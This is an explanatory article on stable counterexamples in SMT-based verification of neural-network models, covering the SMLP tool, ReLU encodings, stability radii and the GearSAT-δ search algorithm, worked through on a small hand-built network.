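# Stable counterexamples in SMT-based verification of neural-network models

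## What does a solver return when an assertion about a learned model fails?

A stable counterexample is a point where a trained neural network violates a stated requirement and keeps violating it at nearby points. The term is used in formal verification, which tries to prove properties of programs and machines mathematically rather than test them on examples. Stable counterexamples matter to engineers who care about a physical device, such as an analog circuit, but can only reason about a neural network they trained on measurements of the device. They state a requirement, and a program called a solver searches the network for a violation. If the solver finds one, it returns the point as a handful of numbers, and the engineers have to decide whether the device would fail there too.

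The term "stable counterexample" and the main algorithms come from the Symbolic Machine Learning Prover (SMLP). Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024) describe SMLP as a tool for exploring a system from data samples and report its use at Intel on analog-level hardware designs. A stable counterexample is an ordinary counterexample that also meets a condition on the points around it, so this section explains ordinary counterexamples first.

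### The system and the model

The *system* is the device or process that the engineers care about. Brauße and colleagues concede that formal methods have had limited success with analog devices, so SMLP works from data instead. The engineers pick some settings, run or simulate the device at each one, record the outputs and fit a *model* to the data. The model can be a neural network, a decision tree or a polynomial. It gives an output for every setting, including those nobody measured, and because it is a formula, a solver can work on it directly.

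Once a learned model stands in for a device, every proof and every counterexample concerns the model. The device may behave differently, and reasoning about the network alone cannot show where. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) list the practice of verifying models but not systems among the field's open problems, although they mostly mean the data processing and other components that surround a network.

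The system takes two kinds of numbers as input. A *knob*, written p, is a setting that the designers fix before the system goes into operation. On a circuit board, the knobs include the distances between parts, the thickness of the wires and the properties of the insulating layers. A *free input*, written x, takes its value from the environment while the system runs. The network receives both kinds as ordinary inputs. A knob's actual value can differ from the one the designers chose because manufacturing varies, temperatures fluctuate and parts age, so a knob set to 7 may sit at 7.02.

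An *assertion* is a condition on knobs, inputs and outputs that ought to hold always, for instance "the output is at most 1".

### An example network

A small network, built by hand for the purpose, will serve as the example throughout. It has one knob p, which may lie anywhere between 0 and 10, no free input and one output N(p). Its building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a very common kind of artificial neuron. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so that R(z) = max(0, z). The network has seven of them:

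N(p) = 20[R(p−1.9) − 2R(p−2) + R(p−2.1)] + 1.5[R(p−5) − R(p−6) − R(p−8) + R(p−9)]

Each ReLU bends the graph of N at one value of p. The first neuron switches on at p = 1.9, and the output rises with slope 20. The second switches on at 2 with weight −40, which changes the slope to −20. The third switches on at 2.1, where the output has returned to 0, and flattens it. Together they produce a narrow spike that peaks at N(2) = 2. The second bracket produces a wider bump with gentler slopes, which rises from 0 at p = 5 to 1.5 at p = 6, stays there until 8 and falls back to 0 at 9.

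The network violates the assertion N(p) ≤ 1 on two intervals. On the spike, the output exceeds 1 where 20(p − 1.9) > 1 on the rising side and 20(2.1 − p) > 1 on the falling side, so the interval runs from 1.95 to 2.05. On the plateau, the same calculation with slope 1.5 gives an interval from about 5.667 to about 8.333. The assertion holds at all four endpoints, where the output is exactly 1. The plateau interval is about 2.67 units wide, nearly 27 times the 0.1-unit width of the spike interval.

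If this network modeled a real circuit, an engineer would probably worry about the plateau but suspect that the spike was an artifact of the network, since a few odd weights are enough to produce one. The network violates the assertion in both places, though, so a solver could return either one.

### Why the solver looks for a violation

Testing the network at sample inputs can miss a violation. Suppose an engineer checks the weaker assertion N(p) ≤ 1.6 at thirty-four values, every multiple of 0.3 from 0 to 9.9. Every test passes, and the largest output is 1.5. The tests miss the spike between 1.8 and 2.1 because the output is 0 at both values. A finer grid would catch this spike but could still miss a thinner one.

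Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) covers the inputs between test points by describing them in a formula. A formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true, and *unsatisfiable* if no assignment does. In plain satisfiability, every variable is either true or false. "Modulo theories" means that the formula may also contain statements from a branch of mathematics. For neural networks, this is usually linear real arithmetic, where formulas use "and", "or" and "not" to combine inequalities between sums of real variables, each multiplied by a constant.

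An SMT solver has two main parts. The first treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and looks for an assignment that makes the whole formula true. The second, the theory solver, uses arithmetic to check whether the chosen inequalities can hold together. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a small example that requires x ≥ 10 and either x < 0 or y ≥ 0. The first part may propose x ≥ 10 and x < 0, which the theory solver rejects because no number satisfies both. The first part then records the conflict and proposes x ≥ 10 and y ≥ 0, for which the theory solver returns x = 10 and y = 0.

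Such a solver answers questions of the form "is there a value such that …?", whereas an assertion is a claim about all values. Every permitted p gives N(p) ≤ 1 exactly when no permitted p gives N(p) > 1, so the engineer gives the solver the negated assertion and asks whether anything satisfies it. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the assertion holds at every one of the infinitely many permitted settings. If it returns "satisfiable", it also supplies values that satisfy the query, called a *witness*. A witness to the negated assertion is a *counterexample* to the assertion. Dolcetti and colleagues still describe this as how SMT-based methods verify a network.

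In the example, the solver would return "unsatisfiable" for the assertion N(p) ≤ 2, because the spike's maximum is 2. For the assertion N(p) ≤ 1, it would return "satisfiable" and a value of p for which N(p) > 1.

### From neurons to a query

The solver needs the network as a formula. The weighted sums inside a network are linear already. The ReLU is not, but it consists of two linear cases. If z is the number going into the neuron and h the number coming out, then

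(z > 0 ⇒ h = z) and (z ≤ 0 ⇒ h = 0).

The arrow means "if … then". In the first case the neuron is active and copies its input, and in the second it is inactive and outputs 0. The formula is exact, because a pair of numbers satisfies it if and only if the neuron could produce that pair.

To encode a whole network one writes such a formula for each neuron and adds equations that connect the output of one layer to the input of the next. The formula grows only in proportion to the network. For the example, the complete query consists of these conditions, all of which must hold at once:

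- the permitted range, 0 ≤ p ≤ 10;
- the seven inputs to the neurons, z₁ = p − 1.9, z₂ = p − 2, z₃ = p − 2.1, z₄ = p − 5, z₅ = p − 6, z₆ = p − 8 and z₇ = p − 9;
- the seven ReLUs, each in the two-case form above, which tie h₁ to z₁, h₂ to z₂ and so on;
- the output, y = 20h₁ − 40h₂ + 20h₃ + 1.5h₄ − 1.5h₅ − 1.5h₆ + 1.5h₇;
- the negated assertion, y > 1.

In one satisfying assignment, p = 7 and y = 1.5. The first five neurons output 5.1, 5, 4.9, 2 and 1, and the last two output 0. In another assignment, p = 2 and y = 2, and h₁ = 0.1 is the only nonzero neuron output.

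The difficulty comes from the two-case conditions. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that everything in a network apart from the activation functions is a conjunction of linear formulas, which standard methods handle easily, and that every ReLU adds an "or". Seven neurons give 2⁷ = 128 combinations of active and inactive. In the example, only eight of these are possible, one for each straight segment of the graph, and the rest contradict themselves (p cannot lie above 6 and below 5). A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations before contradictory ones are ruled out, and nobody can list in advance which are possible.

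The encoding is not exact for activation functions that have no straight pieces, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. Albarghouthi shows the usual remedy, which is to replace the curve with a staircase of boxes. For an input between 0 and 1, for example, the formula allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. A proof is still valid because the boxes contain the curve, but a counterexample may be one that the network itself would never produce. ReLUs avoid this source of false alarms because their encoding is exact. An exact encoding still does not show whether the running network, with its rounded arithmetic, reproduces the solver's answer, or how the system behaves.

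A query with free inputs has the same form, except that x is unknown as well as p. In their user manual for the tool, Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2024) distinguish two modes. In "verify" mode, the engineer chooses fixed values for the knobs and asks whether the assertion holds for all legal inputs. In "query" mode, the solver searches for the knob values as well. Someone looking for a bad p in the example network would use this mode with the condition N(p) > 1.

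The solver returns a counterexample, which is a short list of values. In the manual's example, the assertion that an output y₁ is at least −10 fails, and the counterexample has five values: x = 1, p₁ = 7.5, p₂ = 6.125, y₁ ≈ −58.4 and the value of a second output that the assertion doesn't involve. Here y₁ is far below the bound, but the list doesn't show whether the assertion also fails at nearby values, such as p₁ = 7.4.

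### How solver-based checking of networks arose

To Albarghouthi's knowledge, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) were the first to encode a neural network as constraints for verification. They worked with sigmoid networks of at most 20 hidden neurons. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), they replaced the sigmoid curves with piecewise linear approximations, gave the result to an off-the-shelf SMT solver, and refined the approximation whenever the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the actual network. Spurious counterexamples were therefore a concern from the start, though at that stage the concern was about differences between the formula and the network.

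Huang and colleagues (2017) verified image classifiers by reducing a neighbourhood of a given input to a finite set of points and checking, layer by layer, that the network assigned the same label to all of them. This works for any activation function. But Katz and colleagues object that when the method finds no counterexample, the result depends on the assumption that the finite sets faithfully represent the infinite ones.

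Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, called the direct encoding of ReLU networks straightforward but found that the resulting problems were hard even for modern solvers. Reluplex, which appeared the same year, changed the solver. It treats the ReLU as a basic relation between two variables and lets that relation fail temporarily during the search. It repairs broken pairs one at a time and splits the problem into the active and inactive cases only after trying to repair the same pair five times.

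Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs. They first compared solvers on eight easy queries that all had a solution, with a limit of four hours. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSAT two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. (Present solvers cope with larger networks.)

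A counterexample can reveal either an assertion that is too strict or a fault in the model. In the Reluplex experiments, one property required that, under certain conditions, "clear of conflict" should never be the network's worst-rated advice. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the counterexamples were correct and the assertion was too strict. Another property required that, if the vertical separation was large and the network had just advised a weak left turn, it should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. After about eleven hours, Reluplex returned an input on which the network did neither. The network was a compressed replacement for a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and the table disagreed with it at that input, which showed that the fault was in the network. Simulations had already shown the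 same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

### Why the returned point often lies at an edge

The solver can return any point that satisfies the query, which does not require the violation to be typical or severe. But the theory solver's algorithm tends to stop at a particular kind of point.

That algorithm is usually a form of the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 for optimisation. It keeps a list of bounds and a current value for every variable, starting at 0. While some variable is out of bounds, the method adjusts the values so that this variable just reaches the bound it has violated. Albarghouthi describes the new value as "barely satisfying" the bound. The adjustment may push another variable out of bounds, in which case the method repeats the step for that variable. It stops when every bound holds. Full simplex has a second phase that moves from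 there towards the best point by some measure. A satisfiability question has no such measure and, as Katz and colleagues note, does not need the second phase.

Both works contain an example in which the solver returns a point on the boundary of the constraints. Albarghouthi looks for a point that satisfies three inequalities in the plane, and the search stops at x = −2/3, y = 2/3, which lies exactly on two of the three boundary lines. Katz and colleagues take a tiny network whose output equals its input and ask for an output between 0.5 and 1, and the solver returns the lower bound, 0.5.

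The example network has a strict condition, y > 1, so a point with y = 1 would not violate the assertion. For such cases, Albarghouthi refers readers to Dutertre and de Moura (2006). The standard technique is to replace y > 1 with y ≥ 1 + ε, where ε is a positive quantity that the solver leaves unspecified during the search and sets to a small enough number at the end. One can then run the method by hand on each straight segment of the graph that contains a violation. p starts at 0, rises to the start of the segment, and rises further only if the output is still too low.

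| Stretch of p | N(p) on it | Point at which the search stops | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 to 2 | 20p − 38 | just above 1.95 | left edge of the spike's violating interval |
| 2 to 2.1 | 42 − 20p | 2 | peak of the spike |
| 5 to 6 | 1.5p − 7.5 | just above 5.667 | left edge of the plateau's violating interval |
| 6 to 8 | 1.5 | 6 | left end of the flat top |
| 8 to 9 | 13.5 − 1.5p | 8 | right end of the flat top |

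Which row a solver reports depends on the order in which it tries the combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the width of the violating interval does not affect that order. The point lies at the very edge of the violating set in two of the five rows, where the output started too low and the method had to raise it to its bound. In the other three, the output was already high enough when p reached the stretch, and the search stopped at a bend in the graph.

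"Often" here describes a tendency that follows from how the algorithm works, not a rule or a measured frequency. Solvers also differ in the final value they choose for ε. On the first stretch, the returned point is 1.95 + ε/20, so a solver that chose ε = 1 would return the peak.

The third row is awkward for an engineer because the plateau is a broad fault that might belong to the circuit, yet a solver can report it with a point such as 5.6671. Lowering the knob by a thousandth from there gives a setting where the network satisfies the assertion again. A point just inside the edge of the spike, such as 1.9501, behaves the same way, so the two faults look equally fragile from the returned numbers alone.

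## What makes a counterexample stable?

The example network still violates N(p) ≤ 1 when the knob moves by up to 1.3 in either direction from 7, the middle of the plateau. On the spike, a move of 0.05 is enough to reach a setting where the assertion holds, even from the centre at 2. To distinguish 7 from fragile points such as 2 and 5.6671, a definition of stability has to state how far the knob may move and require a violation at every setting within that distance.

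### The definition

In their manual, Brauße and colleagues define stability for any condition that someone might query, whether it describes a failure or a desirable design. Call the condition Q and write M(p, x) for the model's output. A knob setting p* and an input value x* together form a *θ-stable witness* to Q if

for every permitted p′: θ(p*, p′) ⇒ Q(p′, x*, M(p′, x*)).

The symbols have these meanings:

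- p* is the setting that the designers chose or that the solver proposes. The star marks a fixed value.
- p′ is a setting at which the knobs may actually end up. It runs over all values that the permitted ranges and any further constraints allow.
- θ(p*, p′) is a relation between two settings, true when p′ counts as a possible deviation from p*. All the p′ for which it is true make up the *stability region* of p*.
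- x* is one value of the free input, and it stays the same for every p′.
- M(p′, x*) is the output at the shifted setting. It may vary across the region, as long as Q stays true.

A *stable counterexample* to an assertion is a stable witness to its negation. With the input fixed at x*, the assertion must fail at p* and at every other permitted setting in the region. If it holds at any of these settings, the candidate is unstable, and that setting is called a *refuting point*.

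The input stays fixed because, unlike a knob, it has no intended value to deviate from. A stable counterexample therefore means that one particular input makes the model fail even if the knobs are somewhat off. Sometimes the input is imprecise too, as when a test bench can apply a voltage only to within a few millivolts. An engineer who wants to perturb every input of the model has to declare them all as knobs. This works in a search for counterexamples, where the solver chooses the values of both knobs and inputs anyway. In verify mode it would change the property being checked, because the engineer would have to fix a value that the environment controls.

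In *Bayesian Optimisation with Formal Guarantees*, Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2021) did not separate knobs from free inputs, so θ covered the whole input vector. They wanted to optimise analog components of microprocessors and looked for a point whose *worst* output anywhere in the region was as high as possible. They considered the whole region because operating conditions are uncertain, design parameters have tolerances and actuators are imprecise. Stability therefore began as something designers wanted from a good solution, and a stable counterexample applies the same requirement to a bad one.

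### The size and shape of the region

The relation θ must be reflexive, so every setting belongs to its own region. Otherwise, a "stable counterexample" might not be a counterexample. For example, if θ covered only the settings between 0.1 and 0.5 away from p*, the assertion could fail everywhere in that ring but hold at p* itself. Brauße and colleagues put no other restriction on θ in their paper on the tool, although the solver needs it as a formula without "for all" or "there exists". The smallest reflexive relation is the identity, under which each region contains only its own centre. Verification with stability then becomes ordinary verification, and every counterexample is trivially stable.

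The region is usually defined by a *stability radius* r, which SMLP accepts in two forms. An absolute radius of 0.1 lets a knob set to 7 range from 6.9 to 7.1. A relative radius of 0.1 means ten percent of the setting, so the same knob may range from 6.3 to 7.7. Relative radii suit parts with percentage tolerances, such as resistors. At a setting of 0, however, a relative radius shrinks the region to a point, so requiring stability adds nothing. Relative radii are also not always symmetric. With a radius of 0.1, the region around 10 includes 9, but the region around 9 reaches only 9.9 and so excludes 10. The definition allows this because it does not require θ to be symmetric.

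With several knobs, Brauße and colleagues measure distance by the Chebyshev norm, the largest deviation of any single knob. The region within 0.5 of the settings (7, 6) is then a square box, with the first knob between 6.5 and 7.5 and the second between 5.5 and 6.5. A round ball of the same radius would leave out the corner (7.5, 6.5), which is about 0.71 from the centre in a straight line. The box includes the case where every knob is off by its full tolerance at once, which is appropriate if the parts vary independently. It also needs only two linear inequalities per knob, whereas a round ball needs squared terms, which linear arithmetic cannot express. If the knobs have different radii, the box has unequal sides.

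### Stable points of the example network

The example network has one knob and no free input, so the stability region around a point p* is the interval from p* − r to p* + r. The point is stable if N(p) > 1 throughout this interval. The next table gives the largest radius for each point where the search in the previous section could stop, and for the point 7.

| Point p* | N(p*) | Stable for every radius below | Stable at r = 0.5 |
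|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9501 | 1.002 | 0.0001 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 0.05 | no |
| 5.6671 | 1.00065 | about 0.0004 | no |
| 6 | 1.5 | about 0.333 | no |
| 7 | 1.5 | about 1.333 | yes |
| 8 | 1.5 | about 0.333 | no |

The counterexample at 2 is not stable at radius 0.05, because the region then includes the endpoints 1.95 and 2.05, where the output is exactly 1 and the assertion holds.

None of the points at which the plain search stopped is stable at r = 0.5, but every setting on the plateau between about 6.167 and 7.833 is. This range is the plateau's violating interval with 0.5 taken off each end. An engineer who tested plain counterexamples for stability would reject 6 and 8 along with the spike, and might conclude that the network had no robust fault. Stability therefore has to be a condition of the search rather than a filter on its first result.

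A severe violation is not necessarily stable. The output is highest at 2, but the stable radius there is small. The output can also vary within a stable region. The region of radius 0.5 around 6.2 covers the slope from 5.7 to 6 and the plateau from 6 to 6.7. Across this region, the output rises from 1.05 to 1.5 and always stays above 1.

Whether the spike counts as stable depends entirely on r. At r = 0.04, every setting between 1.99 and 2.01 is a stable counterexample. The definition excludes faults that are too narrow for the region someone has specified, but it does not identify quirks of the network as such.

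### Permitted ranges

The manual illustrates the definition with a function f(p, x) of one knob and one input, and the query y ≤ 0. A witness to this query is a counterexample to the assertion y > 0. At p* = −1, the query is stable for every radius up to 1, and at radius 1 the region runs from −2 to 0. At p* = 0, the query also has a witness, but it is stable only at radius 0 because the region for any positive radius contains settings above 0 at which the condition fails.

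The setting p* = −2 is stable at radius 2. A region of that radius would run from −4 to 0, but the knob's permitted range excludes the lower part. The definition applies only to permitted settings, so the condition has to hold only on the rest of the region, and it does.

This makes sense when the limit on a knob is physical, such as a dial that stops, but less sense when the limit is a design rule. Designers may agree never to set a knob below some value, but a part set to exactly that value can still drift below it. At the edge of the range, a radius of 2 covers deviations to only one side, so an engineer who expects drift in both directions should extend the permitted range before running the query.

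Clipping can also leave a region empty. If the example network's knob may lie between 0 and 10, then for p* = 12 and r = 1 the region from 11 to 13 contains no permitted setting. The assertion then vacuously both fails and holds at every permitted setting in the region. Contradictory constraints, such as p ≥ 6 and p ≤ 5, empty every region and would make every point a stable counterexample to every assertion. The manual's definition therefore comes with consistency checks. Checking a single region is simple because reflexivity puts each centre in its own region, so a region can be empty only if its centre is not permitted.

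### Failing verification with stability

SMLP also applies θ in verify mode, when it checks an assertion A for a fixed configuration p*. It is easy to assume that a counterexample from this mode is a stable one. The two claims place "there is" and "for every" differently:

- The configuration p* *fails verification with stability* if there is a permitted p′ with θ(p*, p′), and there is an input x, such that A fails at p′ and x.
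- The configuration p* *has a stable counterexample* if there is an input x such that, for every permitted p′ with θ(p*, p′), A fails at p′ and x.

A configuration fails verification if at least one setting in its region is bad, whereas a stable counterexample requires every setting in the region to be bad. If p* is permitted and has a stable counterexample, it also fails verification, because reflexivity puts p* in its own region. However, a configuration can fail verification without having a stable counterexample.

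On the example network the same region pushes the two results in opposite directions. With r = 0.5, the settings in question are these:

| | Around the spike | Around the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion fails at p* itself | 1.95 to 2.05 | 5.667 to 8.333 |
| p* fails verification with stability | 1.45 to 2.55 | 5.167 to 8.833 |
| p* is a stable counterexample | none | 6.167 to 7.833 |

Verification with stability widens every fault by the radius on each side, so the spike grows from 0.1 to 1.1 units. This suits a cautious designer who wants to avoid anything suspicious. Someone deciding which failures to take seriously needs the last row, where every fault is narrower by the same amount and the spike has disappeared.

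In the manual's sample counterexample to y₁ ≥ −10, the knob values are 7.5 and 6.125, although the engineer had fixed the knobs at 7 and 6. The solver moved them by 0.5 and 0.125, so the stability region extended at least that far. The result shows that the configuration (7, 6) is unsafe if its knobs can drift to (7.5, 6.125). It does not show that the assertion fails at (7, 6) or at other settings around (7.5, 6.125). The violation at (7.5, 6.125) is large, but its size does not show that it is stable, since the spike in the example network is also highest at a point with a tiny stable radius.

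To look for a stable counterexample, the engineer switches to query mode and enters the negated assertion, y₁ < −10. The tool must then find values for the knobs and the input for which y₁ stays below −10 at every permitted setting in the region.

A stable counterexample must use the same input across the whole region, so a region may have no stable counterexample even if the assertion fails at every setting in it. For example, suppose another small network has knob p, free input x and output R(p − x) + R(x − p), which is the distance between p and x. The assertion is that the output is at least 0.5, and x may lie anywhere from 0 to 10. This resembles a circuit that misbehaves when its input frequency is too close to its tuned frequency. With the knob set to 5 and r = 1, the assertion fails at every setting between 4 and 6, since the input x = p brings the output down to 0. But any fixed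 x breaks the assertion only at settings less than 0.5 away from it, so no single x covers the region and there is no stable counterexample with this radius. At r = 0.4, x* = 5 covers the region and is a stable counterexample.

This fault is present however the knob drifts, so an engineer would surely want to know about it. The definition excludes it at the larger radius because the bad input changes as the knob drifts.

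### Other uses of "stable"

In papers on verifying neural networks, "stable" most often describes a neuron. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a ReLU as stable if it stays active, or stays inactive, for all inputs that the property under test allows. Such a neuron behaves like a linear function, so the solver has one case to consider instead of two. If the example network's knob can take any value from 0 to 10, none of its seven neurons is stable, because each switches on somewhere in that range. All seven are stable if the knob is restricted to values between 6.5 and 7.5.

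Stable neurons do not guarantee a stable counterexample, and a counterexample can be stable even when a neuron is not. Between 3 and 4, all the neurons are stable, but nothing violates the assertion. Around 7.8 with r = 0.5, the neuron that switches on at 8 is unstable, but 7.8 is still a stable counterexample. *SEEV* (2024), which concerns the verification of safety conditions for controllers, uses "unstable" differently, only for a neuron whose input is exactly 0. By that definition, this neuron is unstable only at p = 8.

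"Stable" can also describe a whole network. In MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a network is stable if small changes to the input do not change its output drastically. In control engineering, stability concerns motion over time, and a stable controller brings a machine back towards its target state after a disturbance. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* is about neural controllers with that property. In the 2021 work on optimisation, Brauße and colleagues also use "counterexample" differently, to mean the setting that shows a candidate to be unstable.

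### Local robustness and its relatives

Brauße and colleagues remark in the tool paper that stability sometimes goes by the name of robustness. The best-known form is *local robustness*, which researchers mostly study in image classifiers. A classifier is locally robust at an image if it gives the same label to every image within a stated distance. Urban, in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, calls this "local prediction stability". Put side by side, the two conditions are

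local robustness: for every x′ in the region around x, the desired property holds;

stable counterexample: for every p′ in the region around p*, the desired property fails.

Stability and local robustness have the same logical form, and a tool that can check one for a given centre can check the other. But a failed robustness check yields a single point. At p* = 1.8 with r = 0.5, for instance, the example network is not locally robust with respect to N(p) ≤ 1, because the region reaches the spike. The point that proves this might be 2, which is stable only for radii below 0.05.

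Something similar happens in real classifiers. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) relaxes the requirement that every point in a region be classified correctly, and calls a region ε-robust if at most a share ε of its points is misclassified. Its experiments include regions around images that popular networks had misclassified. For one network, RegNetX, about 4.2% of the regions of a certain size were 0.01-robust, so the network misclassified the centre but classified at least 99% of the surroundings correctly. Under the strict definition, any correctly classified point in a region makes its centre unstable, so the centres of the other regions may be unstable too, for example where 10% or 50% of the points are classified correctly.

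*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) defines the nearest equivalent of a stable counterexample for classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. A provably robust one is a large connected region of inputs, described by a set of perturbations such as changes to pixel brightness or rotations of the image, together with a formal proof that the region contains only adversarial examples. The definition does not divide inputs into knobs and free inputs, and the method determines the size of the region, whereas in SMLP the engineer states it beforehand.

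Stability also matters for *counterfactual explanations*, which are not about faults. They describe the small change that would have reversed an unwelcome prediction, such as the rejection of a mortgage application. Such an explanation is of little use if the person must hit the suggested values exactly. Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, therefore define a δ-stable counterfactual explanation as a point with the reversed label whose neighbours within distance δ all have that label too. (Their δ corresponds to r.) They work with linear classifiers, which assign a label by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The distance from x to the dividing line is |⟨w, x⟩ + b| divided by ‖w‖, the length of w, so the nearest counterfactual with |⟨w, x⟩ + b| ≥ 1 is stable with radius 1/‖w‖. For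 weights (3, 4), whose length is 5, the radius is 0.2.

A linear classifier has a single straight boundary, so adding one inequality to an ordinary counterexample search guarantees stability. The boundary of a ReLU network bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, and no formula gives the distance to it. Checking a known centre is still easy. The solver searches the region around it for a point where the assertion holds, and if there is none, the centre is stable. In a search for a stable counterexample, the centre is also unknown. The solver must then find a point such that the assertion fails at every point near it, and a solver that handles only queries of the form "is there a point such that …?" cannot do this in one step.

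## How does a solver search for a stable counterexample?

A solver finds a stable counterexample by answering two ordinary queries in turn. It first looks for a point where the assertion fails, then for a setting near that point where the assertion holds. If there is no such setting, the point is a stable counterexample. Otherwise, the setting rules out that point and many untried ones, and the solver tries another point.

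### Why one query is not enough

Write Q for the negated assertion. A stable counterexample exists if

there are a permitted p and x such that, for every permitted p′: θ(p, p′) ⇒ Q(p′, x, M(p′, x)).

The phrases "there are" and "for every" are *quantifiers*. An ordinary counterexample query has only the first kind, so the solver can choose the value of every variable. A stable counterexample query also has a "for every", which applies to p′, so the solver can choose only p and x. Treating p′ as another unknown does not work, because with r = 0.5 the solver could then choose p = 1.8 and p′ = 2 on the example network, even though the assertion does not fail at p = 1.8.

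Some SMT solvers do accept formulas that contain "for every". One method, quantifier elimination, rewrites such a formula as an equivalent one without the quantifier. This is always possible in linear real arithmetic, but the formula can grow enormously. On the web page for their datasets from Intel, Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2020) state that two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, cannot solve their problems in this quantified form. The accompanying paper, *Selecting Stable Safe Configurations for Systems Modelled by Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* (2020), gives the versions as Z3 4.8.8 and CVC4 1.7, and neither solved a single problem. The networks had only 21 hidden neurons each, so their size was hardly the obstacle. (These problems asked for safe settings rather than failures, but they combine the two quantifiers in the same order.)

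The alternative is to split the question into queries without "for every". In the simplest version, the solver finds a candidate, checks its region and, if the check fails, excludes only that candidate and starts again. On a continuous range, this may never end. After rejecting 2 on the example network, the solver could try 2.001, then 2.0001, and so on, without leaving the spike.

### The GearSAT-δ algorithm

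Brauße and colleagues exclude a whole range of candidates at a time. Their algorithm is called GearSAT-δ, after the class of formulas it handles (GEAR, for which θ must be reflexive) and the tolerance δ. They designed it to find good settings, but it works for any condition, including a negated assertion. In a search for a stable counterexample, the steps are these:

1. *Find a candidate.* The solver looks for permitted values p* and x* at which the assertion fails and which no earlier exclusion covers. If there are none, the search ends without a stable counterexample.
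2. *Search its region.* With p* and x* fixed, the solver looks for a permitted setting p′ in the stability region of p* at which the assertion holds.
3. *Accept.* If there is no such setting, p* and x* form a stable counterexample and the search ends.
4. *Exclude.* Otherwise p′ is a refuting point. The algorithm excludes every centre whose region, enlarged by δ, contains this point, and goes back to step 1.

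Neither query contains "for every". In step 2, p* and x* are fixed numbers, and the solver chooses only p′. With one knob, step 4 excludes the region around a refuting point q by adding the condition |p − q| > r + δ to the next candidate query. This condition can be written as "p < q − r − δ or p > q + r + δ".

### A search on the example network

Take the assertion N(p) ≤ 1 again, with r = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. Each refuting point then excludes all centres within 0.51 of it. One possible search goes as follows:

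| Candidate | N at the candidate | Refuting point | N at the refuting point | Excluded centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.99 to 2.01 |
| 2.03 | 1.4 | 2.53 | 0 | 2.02 to 3.04 |
| 2.015 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.09 to 2.11 |
| 7 | 1.5 | none | – | – |

The solver starts at 2, the peak of the spike. The region around 2 runs from 1.5 to 2.5, and the assertion holds at 1.5, so 2 is unstable. The resulting exclusion removes most of the spike but leaves the part above 2.01, where the solver finds 2.03. The refuting point for 2.03 is 2.53, and its exclusion removes the part of the spike from 2.02 upwards. The third candidate comes from the remaining gap between 2.01 and 2.02, and the third exclusion closes that gap. With no candidates left on the spike, the solver moves to the plateau and tries 7. The region around 7 runs from 6.5 to 7.5, and the output is 1.5 throughout, so step 2 finds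 no refuting point and the search returns 7.

The number of rounds depends on which refuting points the solver finds. The first candidate's region also contains the point 1.6. If the solver had found that point there instead of 1.5, one exclusion would have covered the whole spike.

The difference is larger at the edge of the plateau. Suppose the solver proposes 6 and refutes it with 5.5, the far end of the region around 6, where the output is 0.75. This excludes centres up to 6.01. If the solver then tries a candidate barely above 6.01 and refutes it the same way, the next exclusion reaches about 6.02. At this rate, seventeen candidates fail before the solver reaches one just above 6.17, which is stable. If the solver had instead refuted 6 with 5.66, where the output is 0.99, that single exclusion would have reached 6.17. Refuting points close to the violating interval are therefore the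 most useful, but the algorithm accepts any refuting point.

### Why the exclusions are sound

If we ignore δ for now, the assertion must fail everywhere in a stable counterexample's region. So if the assertion holds at q, no stable counterexample with the same input can have q in its region. Excluding every centre whose region contains q therefore removes only unstable candidates, including those the solver has never examined.

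Step 1 considers only points at which the assertion fails. If none are left, the algorithm concludes that no stable counterexample is left either. This is correct because θ is reflexive, so the assertion must fail at the centre of every stable counterexample.

When δ is above 0, the solver excludes slightly more than this argument justifies. On the example network, 6.17 is a stable counterexample at r = 0.5, since the nearest setting at which the assertion holds is about 0.503 away. But if the solver refuted another candidate with the point 5.666, it would exclude every centre up to 6.176, including 6.17. The search may therefore miss a counterexample that is only just stable, so a negative answer only rules out counterexamples that are stable at radius r + δ. A positive answer is unaffected, because step 2 checks the region with radius exactly r.

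### Why the search ends

The extra distance guarantees that each new candidate lies more than δ away from all earlier ones. Let pₖ be an earlier candidate, qₖ its refuting point and pₙ a later candidate. Two facts are known:

- |pₖ − qₖ| ≤ r, because the solver found qₖ in the region of pₖ.
- |pₙ − qₖ| > r + δ, because pₙ escaped the exclusion around qₖ.

The triangle inequality then gives

|pₙ − pₖ| ≥ |pₙ − qₖ| − |pₖ − qₖ| > (r + δ) − r = δ.

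The search must end if the solver answers each query, because a bounded range can contain only finitely many points that are all more than δ apart. The same proof works for several knobs when distance is measured in the Chebyshev norm.

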